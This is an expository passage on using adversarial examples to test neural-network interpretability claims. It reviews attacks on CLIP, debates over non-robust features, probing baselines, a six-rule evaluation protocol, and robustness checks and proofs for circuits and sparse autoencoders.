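The typographic attacks came from interpreting a few neurons by hand. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) automated this interpretation and compared the resulting attacks with three others. They used a version of CLIP whose image network is a transformer, which divides each picture into patches and uses attention heads to move information between them.

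Ablating a neuron and measuring how the output changes gives its indirect effect. In CLIP this reveals little, because many neurons carry the same information and compensate for one another. Gandelsman and colleagues instead calculated a neuron's second-order effect, which is what it contributes to the output by way of the later attention heads:

φ(x) = Σ [pᵢ(x) aᵢ(x)] (PWw)

For an image x, pᵢ is the neuron's activation at patch i and aᵢ is the attention that a later head gives to that patch. The vector w is what the neuron writes when active, W is the transformation the head applies to its input, and P converts the result into the space that images and captions share. The sum runs over all patches and later heads. The last factor depends only on the weights, but the activations and attention depend on the image.

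Each neuron's second-order effect matters for fewer than 2% of images, and it points approximately in one direction, r. Because r lies in the space shared with captions, it is possible to approximate it as a weighted sum of text:

r ≈ Σⱼ γⱼtⱼ

Each tⱼ is CLIP's representation of a word, and γⱼ is that word's weight. The words for one neuron include "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and the pictures that affect it most show both boats and cars. This suggests that a picture of one thing might contribute to the score for another.

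To find words that make CLIP mistake a source class for a target class, Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the source's text representation from the target's. They selected the 100 neurons whose directions align most strongly with this difference, v, in either sense. Each word then gets a score:

score of word j = Σₙ γⱼₙ (v · rₙ)

A word scores highly if it has a large weight in neurons that push the classification towards the target. For example, if "elephant" has weights of 0.4 and 0.1 in two neurons, and v overlaps their directions by 0.5 and 0.2, its score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22. (These figures are invented.)

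Gandelsman and colleagues gave the 25 highest-scoring words to a language model, which wrote descriptions of scenes containing the source class and some of those words. An image generator drew the scenes, producing 100 pictures per experiment. The researchers predicted that CLIP, when choosing between the source and target classes, would pick the target unusually often for these pictures. To keep the source as the correct answer, they removed synonyms of the target from the words in advance and discarded pictures that contained the target or lacked the source.

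They ran the same process with three other sources of words. One used 100 random neurons. Another used the neurons' indirect effects. The third ignored neurons altogether and took the words whose text representations were closest to v. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP, with standard deviations over three runs:

| Source → target | Second-order effects | Similar words | Indirect effects | Random neurons |
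|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 2.8 ± 3.7 | 1.0 ± 1.4 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 6.3 ± 4.8 | 0.3 ± 0.5 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 ± 4.5 | 5.0 ± 2.9 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 0.3 ± 0.5 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 ± 4.5 | 1.3 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.3 ± 1.9 |

The second-order effects gave the most failures for every pair. The advantage is clear for dogs and deer and for ships and trucks, but not for birds and frogs, where the gap between 8.0 and 5.0 is small compared with the variation between runs. With random neurons, CLIP misclassified about one picture in a hundred or fewer, which is a rough estimate of how often it misclassifies generated pictures of this kind anyway.

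These results are much better evidence that unrelated concepts sharing a neuron can cause mistakes than the military vehicle that Hernandez and colleagues pasted into three photographs, because they include counts, failures and an attack that doesn't use neurons. But most of the predictions about individual pictures were wrong. Even for dogs and deer, more than three quarters of the pictures did not fool CLIP.

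Gandelsman and colleagues suggest some reasons for the low success rate. A neuron that would push towards the target may stay inactive when another concept is present, and their analysis treats neurons separately. The language model may also leave out the important words, or the image generator may not draw what they describe. These last two problems have nothing to do with whether the interpretation of the neurons is correct, so a low success rate is not by itself strong evidence against that interpretation.

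They propose using attacks like this to measure interpretability methods, reasoning that better understanding should lead to better attacks. Their comparison with indirect effects does this by applying the same steps to two interpretations of the same network. Comparing success rates between papers would be much less reliable, because a better image generator could raise the rate without any better understanding of CLIP.

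## Deciding whether the interpretation deserves the credit

Someone can easily fool a neural network without understanding it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with projected gradient descent. This method calculates how to change each pixel to make a chosen wrong answer more likely, changes all the pixels slightly, and repeats. After ten steps, with no pixel changed by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, the network gave the chosen wrong answer 99.6% of the time.

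An attacker using gradient search needs access to the weights and a few lines of code, but no interpretation. Critics can therefore argue that the test is too lenient. If gradient search fools nearly any ordinary network, a successful attack doesn't show that anyone understands the network.

Defenders of the test can reply that a failure counts as evidence of understanding only if someone predicted and described it in advance. This excludes the simplest gradient attacks, but prediction alone is a fairly weak requirement. An attacker can predict that some tiny change to a given photograph will make the network label it "frog", and will nearly always be right without knowing which change will do it.

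Requiring the attacker to name the exact image doesn't solve the problem either. Nakkiran took images that fooled one network and showed them to a new network of the same design, trained from a different random start. The new network gave the same wrong answer 52.1% of the time, or 82.5% when he limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. So an attacker can predict the wrong answer each image will produce in a network they have never examined, and be right more than half the time.

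That attacker can't say what in the images causes the mistakes, so they can't describe the images well enough for anyone else to make similar ones. Requiring a description rules out this case. But people who haven't studied the network can also describe inputs that make it fail, such as 999 + 1 for an addition network, or an object with the wrong name written on it for an image classifier. The reply to the critics therefore works only if the prediction succeeded because of the interpretation, which depends on how often such attacks would have succeeded without it.

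### How much one success is worth

The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), makes this precise. Suppose a correct interpretation yields a working attack 80% of the time. The table shows how probable the interpretation is after one success, for two success rates under a wrong interpretation and two starting probabilities. (These figures are invented.)

| Success rate if the interpretation is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
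|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.33 | 57% | 13% |
| 5% | 16 | 94% | 64% |

The last column matters because starting from even odds is often generous. A researcher who picked the most appealing of many possible descriptions of a neuron should probably start with lower odds, and then even a surprising success leaves considerable doubt about the description.

An attack can succeed even if the interpretation behind it is wrong, and how often this happens depends heavily on which mistake the attacker is trying to cause. According to *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), copy/paste attacks tend to be much easier to create when the source and target classes are related. Making a network mistake a jersey for a traffic light is therefore much better evidence for the interpretation than making it mistake a bee for a fly, if the interpretation predicted both equally firmly.

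The hypothesis that the interpretation is wrong also covers many rival explanations, and the likelihood ratio can be high against one and 1 against another. For example, the errors that Wang and colleagues found have a likelihood ratio of about 1 against the rival explanation that GPT-2 small simply prefers the rarer name. Testing another ten thousand sentences of the same kind wouldn't change that ratio.

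### Repeated tries

If each attempt has probability p of succeeding by luck, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 65%. For 300 attempts with a 1% chance each, it is 95%. Someone who keeps trying objects until one works will therefore usually find a successful attack, whether or not the interpretation is correct.

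Leaving out failed attempts can even reverse the conclusion that readers draw. Suppose each attempt is 80% likely to succeed if the interpretation is correct and 10% likely if it is wrong, and the researcher makes ten attempts, of which one succeeds. If the researcher reports only that an attack worked, readers will think the result slightly supports the interpretation, because the probability of at least one success is nearly 1 if the interpretation is correct and 0.65 if it is wrong. But the probability of exactly one success in ten is about 0.000004 if the interpretation is correct and 0.39 if it is wrong, so the full record favours the interpretation being wrong by nearly 95,000 to one.

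Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate the effect of luck. In the SNAFUE experiment on similar classes, 6.9% of the patches worked on at least half of the source images. If success were independent across the ten patches for each pair of classes, about 51% of pairs should have had at least one such patch. Casper and colleagues found one for only 963 of the 5,000 pairs, or 19%. The successes were concentrated in certain pairs, presumably because some classes are easier to confuse. A researcher who tries ten similar objects on one easy pair has run fewer than ten independent tests, so ten successes are also weaker evidence than they seem.

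### Patterns that nobody named

An attack can succeed for a reason other than the one the attacker had in mind. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns that help a network classify them correctly but that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

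E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

which means that it correlates with the correct label. It is robustly useful if it still correlates after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the correct label, but small adversarial changes to the input remove or reverse its correlation with that label. Ordinary training reinforces any useful feature, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over patterns that people can't see.

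They tested this idea by relabelling images:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, and alter the image imperceptibly until the network gives that answer. A picture of a cat still looks like a cat.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class, so that the picture of a cat now has the label "dog", for example.
4. Train a new network on these images, which all look mislabelled to a person, and test it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

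If the alterations exploited only quirks of the first network, the second should learn nothing useful about real dogs. Ilyas and colleagues found that it learned a lot:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the target class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

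Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible features should have made the network wrong on ordinary photographs. If every cat is labeled "dog", for example, those features teach the network to call cats dogs. It still classified 43.7% of the photographs correctly, so it must have learned from the imperceptible alterations.

The random-target result is less clear, because a small alteration can also slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target experiment. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the fixed-target version largely to address this concern, since its visible features point to the wrong answer.

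Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are just bugs. He changed the search so that each step pushed one network towards the wrong answer while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. The resulting images fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, a network trained on them scored 2.5% on correctly labelled photographs, compared with 23.7% when he used images from ordinary gradient attacks.

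He also built a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images were all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. Pixel values ran from about −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can tolerate changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image when he altered the pixels by 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

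Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's images support a link between transfer and useful features, because the images don't transfer and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Ordinary gradient search tends to exploit features that other networks share, and an attacker who wants to exploit only one network's quirks has to search for them deliberately.

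Either kind could be the hidden motif that Casper and colleagues wanted to rule out when they replaced their bee patch with a traffic light. Using photographs doesn't completely remove this risk, because non-robust features are by definition present in ordinary data. If someone simply picks a photograph of a traffic light, it should mostly contain patterns typical of traffic lights, not flies. The risk is greater when a program screens a quarter of a million photographs for the ones that work, since it may choose them for patterns that have nothing to do with what people notice in them. Testing new, unscreened photographs of the same kind of object would reveal this, and testing a plain drawing might too.

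Ilyas and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that explanations can't be both meaningful to humans and faithful to the network as long as networks rely on non-robust features. But a narrower interpretation, such as that a network uses snouts to recognise dogs, can still be right even if the network also uses many features that nobody can describe. An attack based on snouts tests only the claim about snouts.

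### The dead salmon

Interpretability methods can also produce convincing explanations when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

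A comparable check on a neural network is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues did this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. They trained probes on BERT, a language model, to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for the same layer in 20 copies with random weights. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

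They calculate the p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if only random computation is at work, as

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. With 20 of them, p can't go below 1/21, or about 0.048. At the usual 5% threshold, a layer therefore fails if even one random copy matches it. This makes the test rather insensitive, so the negative result on film reviews doesn't show that BERT represents nothing about sentiment. The later layers did pull further ahead of the random copies.

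This comparison needs adjusting for adversarial examples. A network with random weights already gets nearly everything wrong, so fooling it means little. It is better to keep the trained network and scramble the interpretation. Suppose a researcher has descriptions of 50 neurons, builds one attack from each, and 20 attacks succeed. The researcher can then shuffle the descriptions among the neurons and build 50 new attacks from the false pairings, and do this 99 times in all. If two of the shuffles produce 20 or more successes, p is (1 + 2)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. That would be decent evidence that the descriptions contain information about their particular neurons, although any single description could still be wrong.

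Méloux and colleagues consider passing a test against random networks a very low bar. They are more concerned that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations. If two pathways in a network can each produce the behaviour alone, a circuit containing only one of them will pass the usual checks, whichever one it is. An attack helps to choose between such explanations only if they predict different failures.

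### A protocol

Constructed failures would be easier to judge if researchers agreed on the rules beforehand. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their different methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing results with null baselines, testing on held-out data and reporting negative cases. These recommendations and the problems above lead to six rules for adversarial examples, illustrated again with the striped deckchair that should make the network mistake horses for zebras.

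1. Write the prediction down first. Record the source and target classes, how you will choose the pictures, and what result would count against the interpretation. For example, "Striped deckchairs will turn at least 30% of horses into zebras, and plain ones will turn fewer than 5%." Leave out any pictures that helped to suggest the interpretation.

2. Match the baseline attacks for budget and size. An attacker without the interpretation should get the same area to cover, the same positions and the same number of candidates to try. Also subtract the errors that the network makes anyway. Casper and colleagues define an attack's success rate in the SNAFUE experiments as the share of patched images classified as the target minus the share of unpatched ones.

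3. Permute or swap the interpretation. Give the person who builds the attacks a description that belongs to a different neuron or class, preferably without telling them which description is real. If spotted umbrellas turn horses into zebras as often as striped deckchairs do, the stripes deserve no special credit.

4. Report every attempt, including objects that you tried once and abandoned. If you have to choose the best candidates, choose them on one set of photographs and measure their success on another.

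5. Predict which inputs will resist. An interpretation should say where the attack stops working, for example when the deckchair is so small that the network can't resolve the stripes. If the attack works everywhere, including where the interpretation says it shouldn't, then something else is probably causing it.

6. Vary the named feature while holding the rest fixed. Edit the same photograph so that the deckchair is plain, and then give it stripes of other widths and colours. If the plain deckchair works equally well, the network is responding to the chair or to the obstruction.

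The sixth rule takes little effort to apply to pictures, and it deals most directly with hidden patterns. Editing the stripes also changes pixels in ways that people can't see, so it helps to make the edit in several ways. Even a careful edit may show that stripes matter to the network without showing that the neuron in question is involved. The third rule, swapping descriptions between neurons, tests that link.

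Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Researchers could follow all six rules and still test an uninteresting claim, or compare it with a rival claim that nobody believes.

### How the studies score

None of the researchers set out to follow these rules, so the scores measure how much credit their interpretations have earned so far, not how competent the work was. "Partly" means they met a rule for some of their attacks or in a weaker form, and "no" means they did not report meeting it at all.

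| Study | Prediction first | Matched baseline | Swapped interpretation | Every attempt | Resistant inputs | Feature varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas, scenes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Casper and colleagues, feature-level adversaries | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Casper and colleagues, SNAFUE | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Pearce and colleagues, digit masks | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
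| Wang and colleagues, repeated names | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Gandelsman and colleagues, CLIP neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Some of these scores are debatable. Mu and Andreas get "partly" for a swapped interpretation because they tried the igloo on networks without the neuron in question. They also get "partly" for varying the feature because they recoloured the water but never replaced the igloo with, say, a brown dome. The low score for the feature-level adversaries applies only to their copy/paste attacks. That study compared its synthetic patches with photographs of the target class, but it had no such baseline for the traffic light. SNAFUE gets "partly" for reporting because its totals cover every pair of classes but come from the same photographs used to choose the patches.

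The scores have little to do with how impressive the attacks look. The bee that becomes a fly is probably the most memorable example in the table, and it comes from the lowest-scoring study. Gandelsman and colleagues fooled CLIP with fewer than half of their pictures, but readers can compare their success rates with those for random neurons and similar words.

Almost no one predicted which inputs would resist attack. Wang and colleagues came closest by including sentences with an extra mention of the giver, which their circuit should handle correctly. For the digit masks, the prediction already follows from the algebra. Gandelsman and colleagues could rank their pictures by how strongly the neurons should push each one towards the target, then check whether the pictures that fooled CLIP are near the top. Both tests could use existing images.

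Other good evidence doesn't fit any column. For example, Gao and colleagues found a link between their model's bracket errors and the channel that carries the average. A similar link is worth looking for whenever the relevant component can be measured.

### When a search finds the attack

Casper and colleagues argued in 2021 that successful copy/paste attacks show that their method is useful because such attacks "require that a human understands the mistake" well enough to exploit it. A year later, SNAFUE reproduced the known attacks without a person choosing the objects, so these attacks don't require human understanding. The people who devised the original attacks may still have understood the mistakes, but the success of the attacks isn't enough to show that they did.

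A successful search supports its underlying assumption that images with similar embeddings have similar effects. This assumption is about the network's penultimate layer and doesn't explain why certain birds make the network output "killer whale".

Someone who looks at the ten photographs that SNAFUE returns and says "black and white birds" has proposed an explanation. To earn credit for it, they need to predict something the search hasn't already found. They could collect new photographs without using the network to choose them, and predict that the magpies and penguins will fool it but the parrots and robins won't. If the magpies don't fool it, the search may have picked its photographs for a pattern the person didn't notice.

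The same test applies to descriptions written by a language model. ChatGPT's summary of those photographs left out the birds' colouring, so it implies that parrots should work as well as magpies. If they don't, the summary is wrong or at least too broad.

Automation may even make the evidence less biased. Casper and colleagues hoped that reducing human involvement would keep people's prior beliefs from influencing interpretations. Unlike a program that searches by embedding, a person choosing what to paste might favour objects that make a good story. But prior beliefs can still influence someone deciding what ten photographs have in common, so two people should describe them separately, and a third should collect the new photographs. This would take too long for hundreds of attacks, but testing a random sample of the descriptions would give a fair estimate of how many are right.

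## What follows when no failure can be built

The rules for judging an attack don't help a researcher who hasn't found one. The interpretation may not imply any failure, or it may predict failures on inputs that the network gets right. Under the strict form of the standard, the interpretation gets no credit in either case.

### Networks with nothing to break

One objection is that this test penalises people for studying a good network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks get 99.92% of the 64⁴ possible lists (about 16.8 million) right. If one of them got every list right, someone could still work out exactly how it did so, but they could never build a failure.

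In the mechanism that Gross and colleagues found, a single attention head gives each number about 3.44 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to into the output. In the list 41, 40, 40, 40, the 41 gets 3.44 units of attention and the three 40s get 3 units between them, so the output should be 41, by a narrow margin. A fourth 40 would presumably make the answer wrong, but the network's input has only four places, so no allowed input can expose this weakness.

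A correct account of one component may also offer no way to change the network's final output. Part of the attention in these networks depends on a number's position in the list. Gross and colleagues concluded that this part hardly matters, and when they removed it, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. Their claim is well supported, but it doesn't provide a way to build an adversarial example.

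Defenders of the standard can reply that an interpretation may imply things other than failures, such as that an input will resist an attack that works elsewhere, or that the network will do something surprising without making an error. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of random tokens and found that the duplicate token heads still attended strongly to earlier copies of the current token. Such sequences have no right answer, but the result supports their claim about those heads. In the number task, one could predict that 41 will outscore the other number by much less in 41, 40, 40, 40 than in 41, 20, 20, 20, although the network gets both lists right.

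Correctly predicting that a network will resist an attack supports an interpretation only if there was reason to expect a failure. If a network is right 99.92% of the time, a prediction that it will get some list right would nearly always succeed even if the interpretation were wrong.

This reply changes the standard to require a prediction about untried inputs that would probably be wrong if the interpretation were wrong. Predicting failures is convenient because most networks seldom fail, so a lucky guess is unlikely, but it is no longer necessary. The practical drawback is that someone who has only predicted score gaps hasn't shown that they could find a dangerous fault if there were one.

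### Why a predicted failure may not occur

The more awkward case is when the interpretation does imply a failure but the network gives the right answer. At least five explanations are possible, and a different measurement helps identify each. It makes sense to start with the measurement that takes the least effort.

1. The input did not excite the mechanism. Record the component's activity on the attack input and compare it with its activity on the inputs that suggested the interpretation.
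2. The network is robust there. Measure the score gap between the right and wrong answers with and without the attack. If the gap shrinks as predicted but stays positive, the mechanism may work as described and simply have too little influence.
3. Another pathway compensates. Look for components outside the proposed mechanism that contribute more to the right answer on the attack inputs than on ordinary ones.
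4. The interpretation is true but too coarse. Separate the attack inputs that worked from those that didn't, and look for a property that distinguishes them and that the interpretation leaves out.
5. The interpretation is false. Change the component directly and check whether the output changes as the interpretation implies.

Compensation between components is easy to miss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this for single attention heads by comparing a head's direct contribution with the change in the output after ablation. In a made-up example, a head directly adds 2 points to a score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, so other components have made up 1.5. Many heads in later layers of the language model Pythia-1B showed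 this repair across a million tokens of text, though it was incomplete. But an attack input doesn't remove anything, so a component that compensates after an ablation may not do so during an attack, and compensation has to be measured on the attack inputs themselves.

### The repeated names again

For example, if the circuit in GPT-2 small worked by removing every repeated name, the model should have had to guess when Wang and colleagues repeated both names, but it ranked the wrong one higher only 23.4% of the time. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues investigated why in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 200 similar passages. In one, John and Mary go to the store, Mary is happy, and John gives a drink to someone. They report that the model ranks the right name higher about 89% of the time, but this figure appears to be the average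 gap between the two names' scores converted into a probability, not a count of passages.

The input did excite the mechanism. One of the heads that detect duplicates responded about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John".

The score gap between the two names fell from 3.48 on ordinary sentences to 2.12 under attack, so the attack pushed the model in the predicted direction, and the model withstood it partly because the gap was large to begin with. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that treated both names alike would have no gap left.

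Nainani and colleagues also tried passages with three Marys and two Johns, where the gap was 1.23. John is the rarer name in these passages and the wrong answer, but on average the model still favoured Mary. A preference for the rarer name might contribute to the model's choices, but it can't fully explain them.

They repeated the circuit search on the new passages to check for compensation. They found the same 26 heads and no new ones, but 10 connections from the second "Mary" joined the original 110. This larger circuit reproduced 77% of the full model's gap, so something outside it may contribute, but they found no sign of a backup route taking over.

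The interpretation was probably too coarse. The model did better when the recipient's name came first, but the rule "remove every repeated name" doesn't account for order. Two of the S-inhibition heads attended mostly to the second "John" even though both names were repeated, while another split its attention evenly. The heads still have the roles Wang and colleagues assigned them, but they suppress repeated names by different amounts.

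Nainani and colleagues trace the effect of order to an early head that favours whichever name comes first. According to the circuit, a stronger signal that Mary's name is repeated should make the model suppress Mary more. But the model did better on those passages, so part of the mechanism is still unexplained.

They also found that the usual way of testing circuits can be misleading. When they isolated the original circuit by replacing all other activity with its average, the circuit beat the full model, with a gap of 2.72 for two Marys and 3.17 for three. The replacement had cut every route into the duplicate detectors except the one from the second "John", which in effect gave the circuit the name to suppress. Someone who tested only the isolated circuit would have concluded that the rest of the network hurts performance. Diagnostic measurements should therefore come from the whole network.

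### A false interpretation and a robust model

An interpretation of the same model, GPT-2 small, fared worse in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026). The interpretation was that the model confused ordinary keys with encryption keys and that this disrupted its search for the name. It seemed plausible because, when given 300 sentences of the original kind, the model failed on 42 of the 45 in which someone hands over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. A sparse autoencoder feature with a label about cryptographic keys was also, on average, 56 times as active on the failures as on the successes.

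If so, removing the feature should have raised accuracy on the 45 sentences. Instead, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. The trouble with keys persisted across five different random samples of sentences, but this feature had the strongest link to failure in only one of them. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped the interpretation.

The ablation is a little less decisive than it looks, because nine other features were almost as closely linked to failure, and removing one may have left the same information in the others. Any first word other than the right name also counted as a failure, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the model picked the wrong person.

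Robustness can also involve more than spare margin. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged prompts by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, and studied cases where language models still answered correctly. They copied activity from the undamaged prompt into the run on the damaged one and measured how much the output changed. Copying affected the output most at the damaged words in early layers, but more at the undamaged words in later layers. The damage had therefore reached the model's internal activity, so these cases differ from inputs that never excite the mechanism.

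Garg and Beck could also predict which damaged prompts would make the models fail. A simple classifier based on the models' activity after the first block of layers gave a failing prompt a higher risk score than a surviving one 78% of the time on average. However, they damaged the prompts at random, and an attack aimed at a particular mechanism might be harder to survive or to predict.

### Why a failed search certifies nothing

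If a researcher spends a month looking for failures and finds none, the network may still be unsafe, because only a proof can rule out failure on every input. Random testing can at least put a bound on the failure rate. If 3,000 random inputs produce no failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on such inputs is below 1 in 1,000. An attacker's attempts aren't a random sample, so they don't support such an estimate even when none of them succeeds.

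The search may also cover the wrong kind of input. SNAFUE, for example, found almost no photographs that reliably made the network misclassify clothing as traffic-related objects, although synthetic patches could do so.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used both attacks and proofs to examine whether an interpretation of a language model survives rewording of the input. They studied two kinds of network that stand in for part of the model and have only a few features active at once. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's activations at one layer, while a transcoder reproduces the output of one of the model's MLPs. People read the features' labels as an account of what the model is doing, so the account is unreliable if the features change while the model's computation stays the same.

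They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and chose a word with many meanings in each. They then reworded the text before that word in three ways: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words with synonyms, or asking a language model to rephrase the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each rewording by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. The table gives the average of this ratio over layers, with the worst layer in parentheses.

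| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.62 (0.45) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.59 (0.35) | 0.54 (0.33) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.33 (0.20) | 0.31 (0.20) |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.49 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.30) |
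| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.38 (0.20) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.45 (0.26) | 0.42 (0.33) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 (0.56) | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 (0.37) | 0.29 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.12) |

A score of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.05 means about two. Ladner and Althoff emphasise drops of 73% and 95%, but these come from the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, which is the least stable of the nine.

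Real rewordings may also do less damage than the table suggests. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that the reworded sentences produced, drew a box around them, and used gradient search to find the most damaging point inside it. Many points in such a box combine values that no sentence produces together. In their leading example, they replace "someone" with "somebody" in a request about culturing a sample, and the features about biology disappear. But those features vanish at the point the gradient search found, which may not be the activation of the sentence with "somebody" in it.

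Ladner and Althoff warn that an attack "only witnesses a single bad input", so the true worst case in the box could be lower than the scores in the table. To find a score that the worst case can't fall below, they used a verifier, a program that calculates what can happen to a whole set of activations at once. When it can't find the exact result, it uses a larger set that is sure to contain it, so its guarantees are sound but can be much weaker than necessary.

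An attack gives a lower limit on the largest difference, in any coordinate, between a replacement network's output and the output it should reproduce, and a verifier gives an upper limit. In the first layer of Llama's autoencoder, the median limits were 0.055 and 0.225 for one synonym substitution, and 0.187 and 1.935 for rephrased sentences. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the verifier's looseness isn't the only reason the upper limit grew.

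The upper limits soon become uninformative as the box grows. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the median limit was 11 when each coordinate could move by 0.01, 320 when it could move by 0.1, and 51,200 when it could move by 0.5. The boxes around real rewordings had a median radius of 0.69, which is larger than any of these. The proofs also treat each layer separately, and Ladner and Althoff can't yet combine them into a guarantee for a whole model.

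Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors lowered the certified error by about 90%. The average number of active features on an unaltered sentence fell from 74 to 14. But the median certified error was still about 50, and only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to remain among the top 20 throughout the box.

Ladner and Althoff think this remaining instability may come from the language model. GPT-2's next-word prediction changes on 21% of the one-synonym rewordings. When the model's computation changes, a faithful autoencoder's features should change too, so a low overlap isn't necessarily a fault in the interpretation. A fairer test would measure the overlap separately for the 79% of rewordings that don't change the prediction, although the computation can change there too.

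Someone planning an attack should check that the feature is still active in the sentence they use. If it isn't, the prediction may fail only because the rewording no longer activates the mechanism.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

A proof can also support the interpretation behind it. Gross and colleagues used their interpretation of their number networks to calculate guarantees of accuracy. Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the result can't exceed the true accuracy. Where the interpretation leaves something unexplained, they assume the worst case. A wrong interpretation can therefore lead to a weak guarantee but not a false one.

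| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement based on which parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

Running the network on every list gives the best guarantee and requires no understanding, so it serves as the baseline here, like a baseline attack. An interpretation is credited for making the proof much shorter without weakening the guarantee too much. The second proof in the table uses a property of these networks to cover all lists by checking only those with at most three different numbers. This takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every list.

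Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same type generally gave better guarantees when a network's attention depended more purely on the size of the number, as one would hope if the guarantee measures faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation that describes a causal mechanism.

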